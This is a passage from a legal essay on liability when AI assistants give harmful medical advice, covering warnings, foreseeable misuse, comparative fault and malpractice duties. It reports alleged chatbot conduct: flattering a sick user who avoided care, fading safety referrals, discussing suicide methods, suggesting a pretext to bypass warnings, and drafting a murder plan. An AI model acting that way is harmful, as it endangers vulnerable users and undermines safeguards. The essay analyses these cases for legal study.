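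The reason for that exception also applies to an assistant that answers a patient directly. A doctor may have prescribed Mara's medicines, but no doctor read the assistant's answer before she did. The developer might reply that it tells users to consult a professional, but this leaves the user to find an intermediary, and she can act on the answer without one.

A developer that supplies a model to a hospital for its doctors has a better argument, because a doctor reads the output first. According to the American Law Institute, Utah's supreme court asks in cases outside medicine whether it was reasonable in the circumstances to rely on an intermediary to pass on a warning. A developer whose model runs inside another company's health app might meet that test if its contract required the app to display a specific warning and the developer checked that it did.

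Advertising to patients can also defeat the rule. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999) concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. Wyeth had advertised it to women on television and in magazines, and the plaintiffs said the advertisements failed to mention the pain and scarring that removal could cause. New Jersey's supreme court held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can owe them a direct warning. It reasoned that the traditional rule assumed both that patients left such choices to their doctors and that drug makers had no practical way to speak to patients. Wyeth's advertising contradicted both assumptions.

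Few states have followed *Perez*, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt such an exception in 2012. Mara doesn't need the exception, because no doctor stood between her and the assistant. The reasoning in *Perez* still helps her, because a company that can show her an advertisement about health questions can also show her a warning.

### How promotion can cancel a warning

An adequate printed warning may fail if the company's marketing leads people to disregard it. The leading case is *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973). Phyllis Stevens died of a blood disease after her doctor prescribed Chloromycetin, an antibiotic known to cause it in rare cases. The label carried a federally approved warning, but the company had promoted the drug heavily to doctors for years, through sales representatives and through advertisements that did not mention the danger. The California Supreme Court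 held that a jury could find that this promotion had weakened the printed warning. It also let the jury infer that the promotion had influenced Stevens's doctor, whether or not he was aware of it.

This doctrine, called **overpromotion**, fits Mara's case well. Physicians make mistakes too, so a reader could believe both the small line about mistakes and the physician advertisement, and conclude that the assistant is about as safe as her doctor.

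The company would point out that *Stevens* involved a sustained campaign, whereas Mara can identify only two advertisements. Her lawyer would use discovery to look for more advertisements and for any internal research on how users understood them.

### *Winters v. OpenAI*

Courts may soon apply these rules to the Florida pastor's suit, *Winters v. OpenAI*. His lawyers set out his allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, dated July 21, 2026. No jury has heard evidence on them.

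Scott Winters, 55, had been ill since 2022. Doctors eventually diagnosed a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first for geography, politics and Bible study. On October 16, 2024, he asked why the top of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and said it was important to consult a healthcare provider.

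Winters alleges that such advice became rarer as his conversations grew longer and more personal. In February 2025, when he asked about a prostate test, the assistant interpreted the result and offered to help with a treatment plan, but did not refer him to a doctor. In March it gave him a dosing schedule for two supplements. His lawyers' graph of his usage over time marks the disclaimers about healthcare professionals, which they say eventually disappeared.

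Winters had a dizzy spell at home in June 2025 and a worse one in the pulpit four days later. Emergency workers examined him after the second spell and told him his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and that he was right to stay in his recliner. It mentioned medications that could help "with a skilled provider", but said he could probably recover without medication. When he said people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

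In one exchange that closely resembles Mara's, ChatGPT approved taking the antidepressants nortriptyline and Lexapro together. It gave little warning about side effects and did not suggest that Winters ask a pharmacist. He does not allege that these drugs caused his later emergency.

A couple of weeks before that emergency, ChatGPT told Winters that his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. Hours before it, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT called "very likely another minor piece of the long story". On the morning of July 13, he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. The hospital found massive blood clots in both lungs (pulmonary embolism). His doctors attributed it to lack of movement and thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. Winters survived but says he lost his career, his ministry and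 his home.

He pleads inadequate warning under both strict liability and negligence. He also brings design claims and a claim that OpenAI practiced medicine without a license. He says the product's only general warning was a "small, meager label" stating that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. He argues that a careful company would have clearly restricted medical use, disclosed the inaccuracy of ChatGPT's medical answers and told users not to substitute them for professional advice. He seeks damages and a court order requiring comprehensive safety warnings and halting ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

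To show that OpenAI knew of the risk, Winters cites its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, which called for more research on emotional overreliance and health effects. The report helps him because it came out 11 months before his embolism. He also relies on a count of weekly health users that OpenAI did not publish until January 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, but it said so only after the Raine family sued in August 2025. Under *Anderson*, later statements like these could still help show that the risk was knowable earlier.

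OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. This is close to the warning Winters says the app should have displayed. OpenAI added that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue.

OpenAI can also point out that in October 2024 ChatGPT told Winters to see a healthcare provider. Winters would answer that one referral about a numb thigh could not protect him nine months later, when ChatGPT was praising him for staying home. His argument resembles the one in *Stevens*, except that the product's own messages diluted the warning, rather than a sales campaign. The argument is good if the full conversation supports it, but the complaint contains only the extracts his lawyers chose.

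The San Francisco court has since added the case to the coordinated ChatGPT proceeding, ArentFox Schiff reports. The warning claim in another suit is even simpler. The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous mix of drugs without telling him it could be fatal, according to Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*.

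### How often medical answers carry a warning

Researchers have counted two different things: statements about the assistant, such as "I am not a doctor", and referrals, such as "ask your pharmacist". The statements have become rare in most models, while referrals are very common.

In the best-known study of the first kind, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each, and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all years, the share was lowest for questions about medication safety and drug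 interactions, the category that includes Mara's question, at 2.5%.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted referrals, which Sharma and colleagues had deliberately left out. Four models answered 227 real patient questions in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. The advice was more urgent for more urgent symptoms. GPT-4o, the model Winters used, gave an explicit or urgent referral in 88% of its answers.

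*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger test, measured both in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 85% of the answers recommended a professional. Only 11% disclaimed medical qualifications, though that rose to 21% when the question was about medication. The disclaimer rate varied widely by model. Twenty-one models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus, a Chinese model, did so in 91%. The 85% figure for referrals may be somewhat high because a model did the counting. In a sample that people also checked, the model counted referrals in 85% of answers and the people in 74%.

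Flathers and colleagues also wrote each case as a patient, a family member and a clinician would. Models referred the user to a professional in 95% of answers to patients and family members, but in 66% of answers to questions that sounded like a clinician's notes. Referring less often is sensible if the user is a clinician, but a patient who pastes in her own medical records might get the answer meant for a clinician.

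The results are less consistent for images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers that involved images. Sharma and colleagues found almost no disclaimers in GPT-4o's answers about chest X-rays by late 2024, yet *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. The difference may come from the prompts. It suggests a plaintiff should test the exact model version and type of question in her own case.

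Two gaps limit what these studies can prove in court. The three large studies sent questions directly to the models, so they didn't count the fixed warning apps display on screen. They also tested single questions rather than long conversations, so they can't confirm or refute Winters's allegation that the warnings faded over several months, although the high referral rate for GPT-4o fits the answer he received in October 2024.

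### Whether users heed the warnings

The closest test of ChatGPT's own footer is in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, 603 American adults read either a misleading AI-written article about economics or a harmless one. Some of those who read the misleading article then saw ChatGPT's exact warning that it can make mistakes and that important information should be checked. They relied on the article's claims as much as people who had seen no warning. This was a fair test of the wording, because participants saw it as part of the reading rather than in small type at the edge of a screen. The result may not apply to medical advice, since people may be more careful about their medicines than about tax policy.

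In a second experiment with 620 people, the researchers told some readers that fact-checkers had found arguments in the article misleading, and summarized the criticisms. This correction reduced reliance. A general explanation of AI's flaws did not significantly reduce it, although the difference between the two was too small to be conclusive. Giving readers both reduced reliance the most.

Evidence on medical advice is weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Depending on the answer, about 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion when it had a disclaimer, and about 41% to 89% when it didn't. The answers also differed in accuracy and tone, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

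Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found no significant difference between disclaimers in small print, bold print and a banner. The survey deserves little weight, because it was done by a high-school student and people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as people who had seen one. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more trustworthy, a possible problem that larger studies could examine.

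A warning should also appear more often when the danger is greater. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found that, for one of the two models, the frequency of disclaimers had almost no relationship to the share of potentially harmful answers. Users of that model could not have relied on the disclaimers to tell which answers to double-check.

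This research gives a plaintiff good grounds to argue that a generic footer is inadequate. The developer can also use it to contest causation, because if people ignore warnings, a better one might not have prevented her injury. The plaintiff can reply that the studies mostly tested generic warnings, while she needed a specific one. She can also argue that if no warning would have worked, the developer had more reason to change the design.

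### Four warnings for Mara

Suppose the company had used one of four warnings, and in each case the assistant had given her the same false answer about her two medicines. The wording is invented, and the results are predictions.

| Warning | Example | When Mara sees it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed footer | "The assistant can make mistakes." | Constantly, in small type | Inadequate |
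| Sign-up notice | "Do not use this assistant to make medical decisions." | Once, months earlier | Probably inadequate |
| General caveat in each answer | "Please consult a healthcare professional." | At the end of the answer | Uncertain |
| Specific warning | "I can be wrong about drug interactions, and a mistake could put you in the hospital. Ask a pharmacist before you take these together." | At the top of the answer | Probably adequate |

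Like the small print in *Spruill*, the footer is worded too mildly for a danger that can put someone in the hospital. It doesn't mention health or tell Mara what to do. The company's best argument is that the footer is honest, always visible and easy to understand. A judge might let a jury consider that, but the company is unlikely to win on the footer alone before trial.

The sign-up notice is much clearer, and a recorded click would help prove that Mara saw it. But she saw it months before she needed it. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told participants at the start to stay skeptical and check each piece of AI advice, and found no overall benefit across four experiments. The notice also tells subscribers not to use the assistant's answers for medical decisions, while the company's advertising promotes its answers to health questions. A plaintiff could use that contradiction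 to make the argument that succeeded in *Stevens*.

The general caveat appears at the right moment and gives Mara an instruction she can follow. *Hood* supports the company here, since a clear instruction doesn't have to describe every possible accident. But the caveat follows a statement that the combination is safe, so she may take it as a courtesy. If the assistant adds the same sentence to every health answer, she has probably stopped reading it. A jury could reasonably find the warning adequate or inadequate, and the caveat's position in the answer might matter as much as its wording.

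The specific warning does best on all four measures. It names the danger and its seriousness, appears before she acts and sends her to someone who can check the answer. The main difficulty is deciding when to show it. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* pointed out in 2021 that a system must recognize an unsafe question before it can give a targeted warning. A system can fairly easily recognize a question about two medicines, but a warning on every such question would soon become as familiar as the general caveat.

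The same method could work for some legal questions. An assistant that calculates a filing deadline could warn that a missed deadline may end the case and tell the user to confirm the date with the court. Counseling is harder, because the harm may build up over months of conversation without any single message that should trigger a warning.

The company could instead show the warning only for pairs of medicines that a database lists as dangerous. The warning would then be rare enough for people to notice, though users might take its absence to mean that a pair was safe when the database had missed it. The plaintiff could also argue at trial that if the company could check Mara's medicines against a database to warn her, it could have used the same check to correct the answer.

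## Deciding whether the misuse was foreseeable

A developer can also defend itself by arguing that the user misused the assistant. In Mara's case, the company would say that it sold her a general tool for writing and research, and that she chose to use it as a pharmacist. In most states, that defense fails if the company should have expected people to use the assistant as she did.

### From intended use to extraordinary misuse

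A use is intended if the seller designed or promoted the product for it. Sellers are also responsible for foreseeable misuse, meaning uses they did not want but should have expected and guarded against. A user's misuse relieves the seller of responsibility only when it is so unusual that no reasonable seller would have planned for it.

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that it did not make cars to be crashed. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that but held that crashes were common enough that the company had to design for them. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager tried to scent a lit candle by pouring cologne on it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court sided with the injured girl even though Fabergé could hardly have predicted that specific use, because the company could have foreseen that someone would bring flammable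 cologne near a flame.

*Daniell v. Ford Motor Co* (1984) reached the opposite result. A suicidal woman locked herself in the trunk of her car, changed her mind and could not get out for nine days. She sued Ford because the trunk had no release handle inside. A federal court in New Mexico ruled for Ford because it found that the company had no reason to expect anyone to use a trunk that way.

As with the risk in a warning claim, the result often depends on how broadly the court describes the use. Under *Moran*, it is enough that Mara's company could have foreseen questions about combining medicines. The European Union's new product liability directive takes a similar approach. Its introductory text includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behavior of children.

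### Who has to prove misuse

The Restatement (Third) lets each state decide who bears the burden of proof. In California, a plaintiff who relies on consumer expectations must show that the product was unsafe in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, including a foreseeable misuse. To escape liability altogether, the company must then prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. A less unusual misuse only reduces the damages.

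Michigan law is more favorable to sellers. Its statute defines misuse to include any use that goes against the manufacturer's instructions, and the seller is not liable for misuse unless it was reasonably foreseeable. The judge decides whether there was misuse and whether it was foreseeable, so a developer could win there without a jury trial.

In Arizona, a seller has a defense even when some uses were foreseeable, if the user did not follow an adequate instruction that she knew or should have known about. The instruction must appear on the product, its container or its wrapper, so a policy on a separate web page may not qualify. Arizona's supreme court held in *Jimenez v. Sears* (1995) that this kind of misuse reduces the plaintiff's damages rather than defeating her claim.

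### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which an AI developer has pleaded misuse. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late fall he was asking it whether he had a mental illness. In their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note. He died on April 11, 2025, at 16.

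The parents' best evidence of foreseeability may be OpenAI's instructions to the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model instead to give such users a space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation". The following February, the parents say, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". A company can have sound clinical reasons for not turning a suicidal user away, but if it writes instructions for such conversations, it expects some to happen.

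The parents also allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

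In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). OpenAI cited terms that prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and tell users not to treat its output as their only source of truth. It also cited its rules requiring parental consent for users under 18 and prohibiting anyone from bypassing its safeguards.

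OpenAI also denied causing the death. Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* reports that, according to the company, Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

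OpenAI's answer lists five kinds of misuse, but the list reveals little about its strategy because a defendant risks losing a defense it leaves out. The 100 referrals are more important. They support OpenAI's claim that it tried to protect Adam, but they also suggest that its system detected the danger more than 100 times, which makes it hard to call his use unforeseeable. Ford, by contrast, had no way to learn that a driver was suicidal.

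The dispute may depend on the full conversations. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted from them selectively. The company had filed the transcripts under seal, but by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. *Raine* is now one of the coordinated cases before Judge Schulman, and no court has ruled on the misuse defense.

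### Whether a ban makes a use unforeseeable

OpenAI's usage policies of October 29, 2025 prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some news outlets and social media users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering health and legal questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, denied this and wrote that the model's behavior had not changed. The previous policies contained a similar rule among those for businesses building on OpenAI's models, and the October version moved it to a single list for everyone.

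If the developer of Mara's assistant had such a policy, it would argue that her question broke the rules. But a ban on a use is some evidence that the company expected it, since companies rarely prohibit things that nobody does. The developer could fairly object that a court reasoning this way would punish it for writing sensible rules. A court can avoid that problem by treating the ban as neutral and asking what the company did to enforce it. The ban would be credible if the assistant declined to say whether two medicines were safe together and sent Mara to a pharmacist, but if it answered at once, she would have little reason to think she had broken a rule.

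The policy also lets OpenAI cut off a deployer that sells an unsupervised AI doctor. That is a good reason to have the rule, but it has little to do with users like Mara and doesn't make a subscriber's question about her medicines less foreseeable.

OpenAI could also argue that the ban covers only tailored advice, and that explaining health information is an ordinary use of ChatGPT. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't do much to support a misuse defense. Either Mara asked only for information, which is a use the company intended, or she asked for tailored advice and the assistant gave it to her despite the ban.

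### Usage data as evidence

Misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected it, and a company that has measured how often people use its product in a particular way can hardly claim that the use was a surprise. A plaintiff can normally show the jury the company's published figures, because the hearsay rule does not exclude an opposing party's statements, and she can request unpublished figures in discovery.

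In January 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 230 million weekly health users and that more than 40 million people a day used it for questions about healthcare. About seven in ten of the health conversations in its data took place outside normal clinic hours, when a user often has nobody else to ask. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) listed "navigating complex healthcare systems" among the ways more than 900 million weekly users improved their lives. A company will have trouble arguing that a use it has presented as a benefit of its product is a misuse.

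Figures for all users show that health questions are common, but not that users will stop a medicine or stay home with a blood clot. The date of the figures also matters, as it does for Winters's warning claim. Data about one user, such as the flags on Adam's messages, is much stronger evidence of what the company could have known about that user.

A developer would not protect itself for long by stopping its count of how people use its assistant, because foreseeability also depends on what a reasonable company would have discovered. A plaintiff could use public surveys to show how people use assistants.

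### From a symptom question to a tricked safeguard

Foreseeability is easiest for a plaintiff to show when the user asked an ordinary question about symptoms. In *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, the pastor's complaint, Winters describes searching online after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms, and later uploading X-rays and laboratory results to ChatGPT, neither of which is unusual. OpenAI can argue that he should have listened to the relatives who urged him to get medical care, but that argument concerns his share of the fault, not whether his use was foreseeable.

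Foreseeability is somewhat harder to show for long emotional dependence, because a developer may sincerely have set out to build a work tool. That argument weakened for OpenAI when its own August 2024 report on GPT-4o raised the risk of emotional overreliance, and plaintiffs in later cases have still more evidence. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. Under the reasoning in *Moran*, the court would ask only whether OpenAI could have foreseen that a troubled teenager might adopt the assistant as a guide, even though no one could have predicted a fatal conversation about Stoic philosophy.

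Suppose a 15-year-old enters a false birth date. Companies know that children do this, just as makers of cigarette lighters know that children play with them. In *Griggs v. BIC Corp* (1992), a three-year-old set fire to a baby's bedding with a lighter. The Third Circuit rejected strict liability under Pennsylvania law because the child was not an intended user, but allowed a negligence claim because the danger was foreseeable. A false birth date gives a developer a better excuse than BIC had, since the developer may have had no other sign of the user's age. The excuse is weaker if the conversation reveals the user's age; Adam Raine, for example, asked about geometry homework and the rules for teen drivers.

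The case is harder when a user uses deception to get around the safeguards, and the closest comparison is the law on altered machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

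A plaintiff would reply that someone who types a misleading sentence has not altered anything. The assistant accepts any text, so a safeguard that fails when a user gives a false reason looks more like a weak safeguard than one the user has tampered with. This argument is strong when the user relies on a simple pretext. The Raines allege that Adam got around warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, and that ChatGPT had suggested one of them. The argument is weaker for a skilled user who spends days defeating several layers of protection, and it hardly applies to someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to remove those protections.

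### When the user harms someone else

Crimes against other people are usually the hardest cases for plaintiffs, because both causation and duty are difficult to establish. A deliberate crime often breaks the causal chain between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), though, it does not if the likelihood of that kind of crime is what made the company's conduct careless. Even if a company could foresee someone else's crime, it generally has no duty to protect strangers from it unless the company itself increased the danger or had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

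OpenAI relies on both points in one of the Florida State University suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI could cite *James v. Meow Media* (2002), in which parents of students killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the killer used. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the killer's reaction to this material was too idiosyncratic for those companies to foresee.

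Those companies, however, had no conversation with the killer. Florida law is stricter with a seller who deals directly with a visibly dangerous customer. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to fill out his form, and he then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's supreme court held that a seller could be liable for supplying a gun to someone it knew or should have known was intoxicated. ChatGPT supplied answers rather than a gun, and OpenAI says it gave only factual information. Still, *Kitchen* suggests that the plaintiffs need to show what the shooter revealed about himself in his chats.

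The families in the Tumbler Ridge cases have a stronger allegation about what OpenAI knew. After a school shooting in British Columbia on February 10, 2026, they filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public (2026) reported their claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not report her to the authorities. If they can prove it, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that the violence was unforeseeable. It can still argue that it had no duty to report her. A service with so many users will flag some people who are writing thrillers or venting, and a duty to report every flag would send police to the homes of many innocent people.

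An assistant that helps plan a crime increases the danger. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If that is accurate, the criminal purpose was evident in the conversation, and the plaintiff doesn't need to argue that OpenAI should have called anyone. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims in suits over suicide and violence to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts.

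### How comparative fault works

Most arguments about a user's conduct reduce damages rather than provide a complete defense. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each side a percentage of the blame, and the plaintiff's damages fall by her share. States differ mainly in how much blame she can bear and still recover anything.

| Rule | Examples | Plaintiff 25% at fault | Plaintiff 50% at fault | Plaintiff 60% at fault |
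|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | California, New York | Loses 25% | Loses 50% | Loses 60% |
| No recovery at 50% or more | Georgia, Tennessee | Loses 25% | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |
| No recovery above 50% | Florida, Texas | Loses 25% | Loses 50% | Recovers nothing |
| Contributory negligence | North Carolina, Virginia | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |

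Only four states and the District of Columbia still apply the last rule, the old common-law one, to ordinary negligence claims, with some exceptions. The choice of state could therefore matter a great deal to someone like Winters, who lives in Florida and most recently led a church in North Carolina.

Comparative fault began as a negligence rule. In a strict liability case, the jury doesn't find whether the seller was careless, so it has no such finding to compare with the plaintiff's carelessness. The California Supreme Court still extended the rule to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), reasoning that jurors could divide responsibility fairly even if the comparison was inexact. Most states now do the same.

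Some states protect a plaintiff who merely trusted the product. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that a consumer has no duty to search for defects or to guard against ones he doesn't know about. But it upheld a 50% reduction in damages for a man whose truck rolled onto him, because he had skipped ordinary safety steps such as setting the parking brake. By that reasoning, a company could not blame Mara simply for failing to double-check its assistant.

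### Mara and the pharmacist's leaflet

Suppose Mara's pharmacist had given her a leaflet with the second medicine, and she had put it in a drawer unread. The leaflet listed the first medicine among the drugs to avoid. Ignoring a separate warning from a professional is different from trusting the assistant, so a jury could blame her for it even in Texas. Assigning her 25% of the fault seems reasonable. The leaflet was specific, and she could have read the relevant line in a minute. But she tried to check before taking the medicines, and the company had told her that its assistant was as accurate as a physician.

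Juries have no formula for these percentages, and small changes in the facts could change her share greatly. It would rise sharply if she had read the leaflet and then rephrased her question until the assistant agreed with her, or if the pharmacist had warned her in person. It would also rise if she were a nurse, or if she had already caught the assistant giving her a wrong answer about medicines.

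Her share would be lower if the leaflet listed the other drug under an unfamiliar chemical name on the fourth page of small print, or if fever or confusion made careful reading difficult. It might fall almost to zero if she had typed the leaflet's warning into the chat and the assistant had told her it did not apply to her.

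## Applying the duties of a doctor, lawyer or counselor

If Mara's pharmacist had told her that the two medicines were safe together, she would have an ordinary malpractice claim against him. The court would not need to decide whether his answer was a product or what his advertisements promised. A company with a professional's duties would likewise be responsible for each piece of advice its assistant gives, so plaintiffs have begun to argue that AI assistants practice medicine or law.

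### What malpractice requires

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The plaintiff must prove that she had a professional relationship with the defendant, that his work fell below the standard of a competent practitioner in his field, and that this caused her loss. If a lawyer mishandled her case, she usually must also prove that she would otherwise have won it.

A lawyer-client relationship can form quickly and without a fee. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman asked a lawyer whether she could sue over the hospital treatment that had left her husband paralyzed. After a meeting of about an hour, he said he didn't think they had a case. He never billed her, and she let the deadline for suing pass. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict of about $650,000 against the lawyer and his firm. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) quotes the court's test, under which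 a relationship exists once a person asks an attorney for legal advice and gets it, if relying on the advice would be reasonable. A conversation with an AI assistant can meet every part of that test except the requirement that the advice come from an attorney.

The same court later relaxed the requirement for doctors. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner telephoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient he had never met. The doctor advised against admission, and the patient died three days later. The court allowed the claim to proceed because the doctor could have foreseen that the nurse practitioner would rely on his advice. Most states still require a doctor-patient relationship, and even the Minnesota case involved a licensed doctor.

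Professional status changes what the jury evaluates. In an ordinary negligence claim, Mara has to show that the developer built or tested the assistant carelessly. Under a pharmacist's standard, she would have to show only that no competent pharmacist would have given that answer, so a developer that had tested the model thoroughly could still lose.

*Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002) suggests what that standard might require. A pharmacy had a record of a customer's allergies and a computer system that flagged conflicting drugs, but it filled her prescription for one of those drugs anyway. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn her or her doctor. Mara would cite the case to argue that checking a database is basic professional practice. The developer would answer that the pharmacy knew of the danger, whereas the model simply gave a wrong answer.

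### What holding out changes

Software is not a legal person, so any duty would fall on the company behind it. Companies are already liable for malpractice by their employees, as a hospital is when a nurse is careless. But that liability depends on a human professional having breached a duty, and no professional took part in Mara's conversation. She would have to show that the company itself took on the duty.

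The plaintiff's best authority is section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It requires anyone who undertakes to provide a profession's services to use the skill that its members normally have, unless he represents that he has more or less skill. The section does not mention a license. Courts have long held unlicensed people who pose as doctors to a doctor's standard, since otherwise an impostor would owe a lighter duty than the person he imitates.

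Holding out is therefore important, and it can mean claiming skill as well as a license. A character that says it is a licensed psychiatrist claims both. Mara's physician advertisement claims a doctor's accuracy but not a license. The claim of accuracy should be enough for section 299A if the company was providing medical services at all. The developer would argue that it sold access to software and that the line under the chat box represented less skill than a doctor's. OpenAI took a similar position in response to the pastor's suit, saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor".

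No reported decision seems to hold an AI developer to a professional standard. I expect most judges to avoid doing so as long as ordinary negligence is available, because a developer doesn't examine patients, choose its clients or know most of what a doctor would know about them. A plaintiff could still use professional practice as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have designed the assistant to do.

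### Starting to help

Plaintiffs can also establish a duty under section 323 of the Restatement (Second), on **negligent undertaking**. A person who starts to help someone, even with no obligation to do so, must use reasonable care if he should recognize that the help is necessary for the other person's physical safety. He is liable for physical harm if his carelessness increased the danger, or if the harm occurred because the other person relied on him. The rule applies whether or not he was paid, so users of a free tier can invoke it even if they have no warranty.

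The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a barge ran aground near a lighthouse whose lamp had allegedly failed. The Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there, but once it chose to and sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the lamp working or warn them that it was out.

Mara's claim fits this rule fairly well. Anyone who answers a question about combining medicines should realize that the answer affects the user's safety. If the assistant had said it could not check, she would probably have called a pharmacist. The developer would argue that it undertook only to generate text. *Winter*, the mushroom case, supports that argument, because readers' reliance on the guide did not create a duty for its publisher. But *Winter* differs from Mara's case because the publisher never answered a reader's question about a particular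 mushroom.

The rule may also apply to safety systems. Adam Raine's parents could argue that OpenAI undertook to watch over him when it allegedly flagged his messages for self-harm. They would struggle to show reliance if neither they nor Adam knew about the flags, so they would have to prove that the monitoring put him in more danger than he would have been in without it. That requirement makes the rule less likely to discourage monitoring, because a developer that tries to protect users does not automatically take on a full duty to protect them.

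Section 323 covers only physical harm. It could support a claim over an overdose or a suicide, but not one by a tenant who lost his deposit after asking the assistant about his lease.

### Licensing statutes as proof of carelessness

Under the doctrine of **negligence per se**, a plaintiff can use the breach of a safety statute to help prove carelessness. She generally has to show that the statute protects people like her against the kind of harm she suffered, and that the breach caused the harm. Plaintiffs in some of the first ChatGPT suits apply the doctrine to California's ban on assisting suicide. Others could try the same with statutes that forbid practicing medicine or law without a license.

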